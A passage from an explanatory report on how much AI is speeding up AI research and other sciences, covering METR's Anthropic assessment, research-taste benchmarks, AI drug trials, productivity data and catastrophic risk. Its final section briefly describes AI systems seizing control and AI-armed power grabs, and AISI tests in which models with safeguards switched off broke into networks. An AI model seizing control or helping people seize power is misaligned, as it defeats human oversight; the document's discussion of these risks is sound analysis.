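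Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, and it wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removed material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and the analysis of bottlenecks, although METR reported seeing no bottlenecks that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

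METR's finding is good evidence that the loop exists and is no longer small, but it doesn't show that λ + φ is above 1. Anthropic was also hiring people and buying chips during this time, so outside investment was still driving much of its progress. And a company that moves from one steady pace to another twice as fast has accelerated only once, while an explosion requires the pace to keep rising.

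### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the pace of AI progress probably takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains step by step. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

AI ability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, as in the square-root formula, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic's researchers were getting about ten times as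 much done.

That figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally, but the match isn't strong support for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey offered little evidence about risk, given its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty people have answering such questions accurately.

Another METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, made a lower guess in July. He thought overall research progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. In the same note, METR (2026) lists reasons why the amount of code researchers write overstates their progress. AI code may be wordier than human code, and people may use AI to write low-stakes programs they would otherwise have skipped.

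If Cotra is right about a tenfold gain, AI must have taken over work that used to fill about nine-tenths of researchers' time, unless it also speeds up the work they still do.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarises it, the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

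In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report, and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

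On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which the company said it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the safety document concerns a single model, while the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research. But the announcement is partly a forecast, so it adds less to METR's evidence than a measurement would.

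### Choosing experiments

If a shortage of chips limits AI research, an AI that chooses better experiments helps as much as more chips would. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful requests, and recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

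To separate judgement from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, write and run all the code. The person or model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one advanced chip, spread over at most five days. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared each model with the best human attempt at each task, a tougher standard than the average expert.

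Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it typically needed less than half as much chip time to reach the same score, though the confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. A run also cost about a thirtieth as much. Among leading models, efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. Judged by final score, regardless of how much chip time they used, the models had improved at a constant rate since 2023, doubling about every 14.6 months, while the speed at which they reached a good answer had improved at an increasing rate. Speed is the relevant measure for an argument about scarce chips, but final score is the relevant one for an argument about AI discovering things people can't.

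Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately chose tasks that a computer could score quickly. The models always had a clear goal and received a score after each experiment.

### Choosing what to do

A research group called CRUX removed those aids in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The group took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a prediction program meets data unlike its training data. The group gave each question to an AI agent running on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote.

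They rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, and their first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas. But they gave up good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

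An AI reviewer that the agents could consult warned them about many of the problems that the human experts later found, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. But they didn't hide bad results, and they dropped attractive claims that their experiments failed to support.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions in mind. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't unique to Claude. But both models were older than Opus 5.5, the best performer in TasteVal.

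### How both results can be right

The same model wrote code for everyone in TasteVal and handled the engineering in CRUX, but it had more to decide in CRUX. In TasteVal, it had to find the quickest way to a better score, while in CRUX it had to decide what would count as an answer, whether a failed test was a reason to try harder or to give up, and when the work was good enough.

Other tests from 2026 show a similar gap. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste*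 (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what scientists went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse on the specific approaches.

The last two tests score models on agreement with people, so a model would lose marks for having a better idea than anyone else's. This scoring can't explain the CRUX rejections, where the experts objected to bad reasoning. Sayash Kapoor, who helped lead CRUX, and two colleagues describe the overall pattern as a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*).

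How much this gap slows the loop depends on how AI companies make progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily raising scores on well-defined measures. If it comes mostly from raising scores, AI could speed up its own development a great deal before it can write a good paper, and METR's finding is what we would expect. But METR also measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers. The loop may be producing systems that keep getting better at such tasks while people still make most of the choices. Those choices would then become the bottleneck, unless skill at checkable work eventually carries over to them.

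### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will take over AI research. An early milestone in its model is an "automated coder", meaning AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group first estimated when this would happen from the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. It later decided this method was weak, because nobody knows how long the tasks would need to be, and began looking at how much AI speeds up programmers instead.

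The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026 reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the odds of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The authors put the chance at between 35% and 65% that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

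The main evidence for these forecasts was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, so they don't independently confirm what METR found at Anthropic. They should change if that kind of estimate turns out to be wrong. For the forecasts to come true, AI would also have to get much better within about a year at the judgement that the CRUX agents lacked.

But recent forecasts have been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026.

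TasteVal shows how much forecasts depend on extending a trend. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Project's model and assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every three months. They called this a naive substitution. The model's probability that better research judgement alone would set off an explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. If the three-month doubling continues, the best AI model in October 2027 will be about 37 times as efficient as the human experts. The confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, which gives a range from about 300 times as efficient down to about 12.

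## How much has AI sped up other fields, and what holds it back?

AI researchers can test many of their ideas on a computer within hours or days, but biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and drug companies have to wait to see whether patients get better. So even if METR's estimate is right and Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, AI may have sped up medicine or materials science much less. Conclusion 5 of the argument is that AI changes the course of such fields, and by late 2026 researchers had begun to measure whether it was doing so.

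### Two predictions

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Amodei runs Anthropic and used to work as a biologist. By "powerful AI" he meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The 5 to 10 years would start once such a model exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026.

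Amodei takes his method from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little once it has run out of planes. He suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He lists five factors that can limit the benefit and suggests how people or AI might eventually loosen some of them.

| Limiting factor | Example | What might loosen it |
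|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Experiments in a dish that replace experiments on animals |
| Lack of data | Physicists have many theories but few measurements to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Better measuring tools in biology, but little for true chaos |
| Constraints from people | Rules on clinical trials, and habits that people won't change | Better trial procedures |
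| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up in biology because he thinks a few tools and techniques, perhaps one major discovery a year, drive more than half of its progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent matters more than luck. He also thinks many of them could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, for example, which is part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

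This is a reasonable argument, though hindsight makes discoveries look easier than they were. Biologists also spent much of those 25 years sequencing genes and finding out how CRISPR works. Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to be done one after another.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expected much slower change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society. They separated several stages:

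- **Invention** is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation** is the development of products that use those methods.
- **Adoption** is a person's or a company's decision to use a product.
- **Diffusion** is the spread of the technology through society as more people and organisations use it.

Each stage can only move so fast, so a much better model doesn't necessarily make hospitals much better within months. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be important. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that decides its own future. They gave decades as their median expectation, without attaching probabilities.

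These stages describe how AI reaches its users. A drug that researchers invent with AI has to go through similar stages, from the first molecule to the pharmacy. Researchers might adopt AI quickly while patients wait a long time for the drugs.

Amodei, like Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that other factors will heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first. He expects intelligence to overcome most of these limits within a few years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep changing at roughly their usual pace.

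### "Thinkism" and the last invention

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, criticised such optimism in 2008, long before Amodei's essay. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that a great enough intelligence could solve problems like cancer or ageing just by thinking about them. He argued that nobody, however clever, could work out how people age from the existing data. Someone has to do the experiments, which are slow because living things take time to grow old.

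Kelly is right that thinking can't replace all experiments, but it can reduce the number needed. Suppose a laboratory tests one idea a year and needs ten tries to find one that works. A better judge of ideas who needed only two tries would save eight years, even though no experiment ran any faster. The AI Amodei imagines would also design and direct experiments, so it wouldn't depend on thought alone.

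In a March 2026 article carried by the Taipei Times, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey replied to Good's claim about the last invention by comparing discovery to a chain. In 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because one rubber seal failed in the cold, although its engines and software were among the best in the world. Similarly, an AI that excels at early medical research won't improve anyone's life unless somebody can test the resulting drug, manufacture it and get it approved.

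Frey also argued that for Good to be right, AI would have to outperform people who are using AI, not just people working without it. He gave the example of Go, where AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but researchers showed in 2023 that an amateur could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions. The researchers had found this weakness by training another program to search for it. The example is therefore good evidence that a very strong AI system can have surprising weaknesses, but weaker evidence that people will always be the ones who find them.

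Frey's third point was that much practical knowledge isn't written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see Henry Ford's factories because they couldn't learn from blueprints how the workers organised production. The need for unwritten knowledge probably slows the spread of an invention to new places more than it slows invention. Ford's engineers already had the know-how, and a company like Ford could combine it with AI straight away.

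### Delays, limits and reform

A slow step can delay the gains from AI and also make them smaller. Suppose drug companies start trials of 100 new drugs a year, each trial takes seven years, and AI lets the companies find 1,000 equally promising drugs a year. If they have enough patients, doctors and money to test them all, ten times as many drugs will succeed each year, but only after the seven-year trials. If a shortage of patients or money limits them to testing 200 a year, the number of successes will only double, after the same delay.

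Long trials alone are therefore compatible with Amodei's prediction of a large speed-up, as long as many can run at once. A shortage of trial capacity would be a bigger problem for his prediction. He replies that trials are large and slow mostly because the average new drug barely works. He is right about the statistics, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to prove it. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. But his reply requires AI to find better drugs, because more drugs of ordinary effectiveness would only lengthen the wait for trials.

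In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to study such bottlenecks. They complain that some people expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, while others treat existing institutions as permanent and stop thinking once they have identified an obstacle. Kapoor and his colleagues would rather ask whether people can remove the obstacle. In medicine, for example, they want to know what prevents companies from testing more drugs by computer simulation, and how regulators could work differently.

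The slow forecast therefore depends partly on policy, because a country that reforms its drug trials could benefit from AI sooner than one that doesn't. But reform also takes time. Before regulators can trust a simulation in place of a trial, someone has to compare its predictions with results from real patients, and only ordinary trials can supply those results.

### Does slow adoption make AI normal?

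Members of the AI Futures Project argued in a 2025 reply, "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", that people were already adopting AI faster than the normal-technology view suggests. Their *AI 2027* scenario contains a different reply, which is that slow adoption in hospitals and schools wouldn't prevent the most important speed-up. In the scenario, that speed-up happens inside AI companies, which use their best models for AI research before anyone else can adopt them.

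Another reply is that slow adoption doesn't show that AI is the same kind of technology as earlier ones, because adoption depends on price, law and habit as well as on what a technology can do. Aeroplanes carried very few passengers in their first 15 years, but they were already different in kind from ladders. Fast adoption wouldn't show that AI is different in kind either, because people took up smartphones very quickly.

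This reply seems right, but it doesn't refute most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They wrote mainly about how a technology and a society affect each other, and AI could be a new kind of producer and still spread at an ordinary speed. Slow adoption is a reason to expect the changes in conclusion 5 to come later, but it has little bearing on premise 2, which only requires that AI can add to intelligence.

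Adoption also varies widely between groups. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of workers in a summer 2026 survey of 38,375 American adults didn't use AI regularly. Only 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

Researchers seem to be well ahead of other workers in using AI. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a worldwide survey in which the share of researchers using AI tools rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, though only 27% thought they had enough training in using them. If AI changes the pace of invention, its spread among researchers matters more than its spread among everyone else.

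### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture of how scientists use AI. The researchers, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, analysed about 15 million conversations and other interactions with Google's Gemini models, catalogued more than 2,600 specialised models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK.

Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on research. They used language models for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions in their own fields.

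If scientists who work 45 hours a week spent all seven saved hours on equally useful research, the effect would be like having 18% more scientists. In the growth model with a φ of −2, that would eventually raise productivity by about 6%. This is a worthwhile gain for a new tool, but far less than a century of progress in a decade.

Even 18% may be too high. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that Codreanu's team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

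About 44% of the scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as doing experiments or collecting data. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. We would expect this if AI speeds up thinking but not testing.

A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. A laboratory that can test only ten ideas a year is better off choosing them from 200 than from 20, if someone can tell which are best. But the scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, so some of the extra ideas may not be worth testing.

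Automated laboratories could shorten the queue of experiments, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can still do only a limited range, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

OpenAI's own research found a similar pattern in how scientists use AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages about science.

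In a survey for the same study, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that 250 people answered by imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers are forecasts, and they had signed up to use the product.

### More papers on fewer topics

Surveys depend on what scientists believe about their own work, but their publications are a public record. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* accepted for publication, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded mathematics and computer science, which makes it especially relevant to AI's effect on other fields.

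Researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, and checked a sample of its classifications against those of human experts. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of those examined. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers each year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders about 1.4 years earlier.

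These figures don't show that AI tripled anyone's output, because ambitious, well-funded scientists may be more likely to try new methods and would have published more anyway. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people whose careers had started similarly, but that comparison can't rule out every such difference. Scientists can also publish more papers without making more discoveries.

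To compare the range of topics, they placed every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely batches of papers spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. The availability of data seemed to be an important reason, since scientists used AI most in areas that already had a lot of data.

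AI papers were under 1% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole very much. But the finding gives some reason to doubt premise 3, that a change in the producer reaches all its products. If AI mainly helps where data are plentiful, a field such as rare diseases, where data are scarce, could gain little.

Most of the papers also predate large language models and used older machine learning methods. More general models may spread more evenly. Fengli Xu, one of the study's leaders, sometimes asks an audience of scientists whether AlphaFold would help with their research, and few raise their hands. He told sciencenews.dk (*Using AI gives researchers a career boost*) that perhaps 80 to 90% say yes when he offers them a junior PhD student instead.

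### From code to finished software

Software is useful for studying bottlenecks because programmers have used AI heavily and their work leaves a record at each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Using the earlier year reduced the risk that the comparison group included undetected AI users.

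The table shows how much output rose for developers who used all three generations of tools: programs that suggest the next few lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
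| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Finished releases | 1.3 times |

Each stage after writing code still needs people, who review changes and decide when a program is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimated a low elasticity of substitution, about 0.25, between AI's output and this human work. As a rough illustration, if code and the human work that follows it were equally important, an unlimited supply of code would raise final output by only 26% at that elasticity.

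A 30% rise in releases is a large gain for a single set of tools, and it is a much better measure of AI's effect than the 17-fold rise in lines of code. When a company's engineers write ten times as much code, what the company produces will probably increase by far less.

The gains shrank further when the software reached the public. The number of new apps rose in most of the four online marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. The extra apps may not have been very good, or people may have needed more time to find them. People also have limited time to use apps.

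Medicine may differ from software at this last stage. Amodei points out that effective medical treatments generally reach patients once they exist. A cure for Alzheimer's disease wouldn't compete for attention with thousands of similar cures. So although the coding study is good evidence that human work between the idea and the product can absorb most of a speed-up, we can't infer much from it about the demand for major inventions.

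### The materials study that MIT disowned

For about six months, there seemed to be strong evidence that AI greatly speeds up invention in the physical world. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about a large American company's laboratory. According to the paper, the company gave more than 1,000 scientists an AI tool, in stages and in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and their work supposedly led to 17% more new products.

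In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the study that Baily and colleagues removed from their work on generative AI. It also had no confidence in the truth of the research. MIT's statement appears in an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which had referred to the study.

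The paper had seemed so valuable because random assignment would have separated the effect of AI from the talent of the people who chose to use it, which Hao and colleagues could only partly do. It also claimed to follow discoveries from the laboratory to actual products, as Demirer and colleagues later did for software. Surveys and publication counts cannot replace a study that does both.

Readers should drop any confidence they gained from the study's 44% figure, or from later articles that relied on it. But losing the study doesn't show that AI is useless for discovering materials.

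### Drugs in clinical trials

Drug development gives the clearest record of AI's progress in a physical field, because companies have to register their trials and regulators decide which drugs work. No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by the autumn of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. But IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed phase 1.

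Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, was the closest to approval. In two large trials, 69 to 71% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo. It also beat a rival pill, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

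Zasocitinib may not deserve the label "AI drug". Nimbus, which discovered it, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and aimed at a target that biologists already knew. AIAIAI.FYI quotes the company's head of research as saying that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". An approval in March would therefore be stronger evidence of the drug's quality than of AI's contribution.

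Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a better test. The disease scars the lungs, and the drug's developers used generative AI to find both the molecule and the protein it blocks. In an early trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company behind the drug, announced in September that the first patient had received it in a phase 3 trial. That trial will involve about 320 patients for a year each, and its organisers expect the main results in October 2029.

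To judge whether AI improves drugs in general, we need success rates in clinical trials. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a drug is safe, and phase 2 is the first real test of whether it works. In a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, described by ProMarket, 80 to 90% passed phase 1, compared with a historical rate of about half. Only about 40% passed phase 2, which is typical.

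The size of AI's advantage in phase 1 depends on the success rate it is compared with. The FDA estimates that roughly 70% of drugs move on from phase 1. If AI raises the rate from 50% to 85%, companies get 1.7 times as many drugs into phase 2 from the same number of trials, but only 1.2 times as many if the starting rate is 70%. With two dozen molecules, a few lucky results could also make a big difference.

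The phase 2 rate matters more, because it reflects how well researchers understand the disease. AI seems to have helped chemists make safer molecules, but there's no sign yet that it helps them choose the right target in the body more often. Some AI drugs have failed outright. One, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI, never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

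However, these results come from older AI. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and any drug that has finished phase 2 must have entered development years ago. The trials reported so far can't show what the models of 2026 will do for medicine.

### Productivity and growth

If AI were already transforming the economy, productivity figures might show it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter than a year earlier. That was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and close to the long-run growth rate of income per person.

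The whole economy grew faster in the same quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3%, but Axios reported that this partly reflected investment in building AI. Building a data centre adds to output even if its computers never do anything useful.

The productivity figure is evidence against a large effect so far. It doesn't rule out a moderate one, because productivity might have grown by only 1.5% without AI. It also shows very little about AI's effect on research, since even a doubling of discoveries in 2026 would take years to affect what businesses produce.

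### When would a changed trend show?

Outside computing and mathematics, AI has so far brought the clearest changes to hurricane forecasting and to predicting the shapes of proteins. Both gains are large, but they came from specialised tools, and each so far looks more like a one-time jump than a lasting rise in the field's rate of progress. In medicine as a whole, there is no visible change in the trend yet, and materials science has no trustworthy measurement that could detect one.

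How long a change in productivity growth takes to become visible depends on its size and on how much the figures normally vary. Suppose growth averages 2% but typically differs from that by 1.5 percentage points in any one year. A lasting rise to 3% would take about nine years to stand out, and a rise to 2.5% would take about 36. A jump to 10% would be obvious almost at once. No change was visible by late 2026, which is good evidence that explosive growth had not begun, but almost no evidence against a modest, lasting improvement.

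Delay obscures AI's effect on drug approvals more than noise does. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so a doubling would be easy to notice. But according to AIAIAI.FYI, phase 1 trials typically take several months, phase 2 up to two years, and phase 3 one to four years. Laboratory work and the FDA's review take more time. Most drugs that researchers design with the models of 2026 would reach patients in the early or mid-2030s at the earliest.

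Phase 2 results will arrive sooner and may be the best early sign. If AI raised the success rate from 40% to 60%, it would take at least about 24 completed trials to distinguish the improvement from luck, and 50 or more would be much better. Companies could have that many results for drugs from the current generation of models by around 2030. A rate still near 40% would suggest that AI was giving companies more drugs to test but not a better understanding of disease.

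## What does the argument imply for catastrophic risk?

A company that designs a drug with AI still has to spend years showing regulators that it works, but someone who designs a weapon with AI doesn't. Bottlenecks may therefore delay AI's benefits more than its dangers. This matters most for catastrophic risks, which range from disasters that kill a large share of humanity to human extinction.

If AI acts on invention, it could speed up work on dangerous technologies as well as useful ones, and leave people less time to respond to each new danger. Both risks follow from conclusion 5 (that AI alters the course of other fields) and some ordinary facts about people and institutions. They would exist even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. Many writers also fear that AI will act on aims of its own, but that fear depends on further premises about what aims AI systems would have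 and what they could do to achieve them.

### Dangerous inventions would come sooner too

According to premise 3, a change in the producer affects all its products, which include weapons. Bostrom expected a superintelligence's inventions to include weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". A country with such weapons could attack a nuclear-armed rival without fearing retaliation. The rival might therefore attack first, while it still could.

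AI could also cause harm that nobody intends. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research group GovAI, argues that AI will probably lead more people to do more ambitious biological experiments, and faster. If laboratories run ten times as many experiments with dangerous microbes, they will have more accidents unless each experiment becomes at least ten times as safe. GovAI is particularly concerned about well-meaning hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that lack safety systems.

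The clearest recent evidence concerns cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks that it builds. In April 2026, it reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 1, two OpenAI models had broken into a better protected network without human help. They succeeded in every completed run, although AISI hadn't deliberately left them a way in. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time.

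AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the public might not be able to get the same help. But the result shows that the ability exists and has grown quickly, and someone who stole such a model might be able to use it.

Defenders can use AI too, as Anthropic did when Claude found and fixed bugs in open-source software. Which side gains more may depend on how quickly each can put the AI's results to use. A software company can release a fix within days, but hospitals may take months to install it. A new disease spreads without the factories and clinical trials that a new vaccine needs. AI could therefore help attackers and defenders equally with research and still favour attackers overall.

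### Less time to respond

Faster progress raises the total risk of catastrophe only if people handle each danger worse when they have less time. Suppose that each year's worth of progress, at today's pace, carries a 0.1% chance of an invention that causes a catastrophe. If that chance stays the same when progress speeds up, a century's worth carries a risk of about 10%, whether it takes a hundred years or ten.

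William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people would handle technological change worse if it came much faster. They imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade. In that decade, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

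If technology advanced ten times as fast, people would still think and talk at their usual speed, so the result would not just be the same history happening sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, the US drug regulator's advisers met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice.

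AI advisers could help decision-makers recover some of this time, as MacAskill and Moorhouse accept, but a president would still have to decide whether to trust the advice. The severity of the problem also depends on how much progress speeds up. If progress were only twice as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about six and a half days, well above the 24 hours that worried Robert Kennedy.

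### Many hazards at once

Suppose a government needs five years to deal with each major new hazard. If a hazard arrives every ten years, the government is busy half the time. If one arrives every year, the government has to deal with five at once, probably with many of the same experts.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect hazards to overlap like this. They list engineered diseases, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, much larger nuclear arsenals and AI systems that seize control. They also list decisions that may be hard to reverse, such as who owns resources in space and what people owe to digital minds. They think the yearly risk of a global catastrophe would be significantly higher for many years, though they also expect great benefits and don't predict disaster.

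One hazard MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is that people could use AI to seize power. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. An army of machines that always obeyed would remove this protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before the danger of AI itself taking over, because it's easier for an AI to help people who already have power than to seize power alone.

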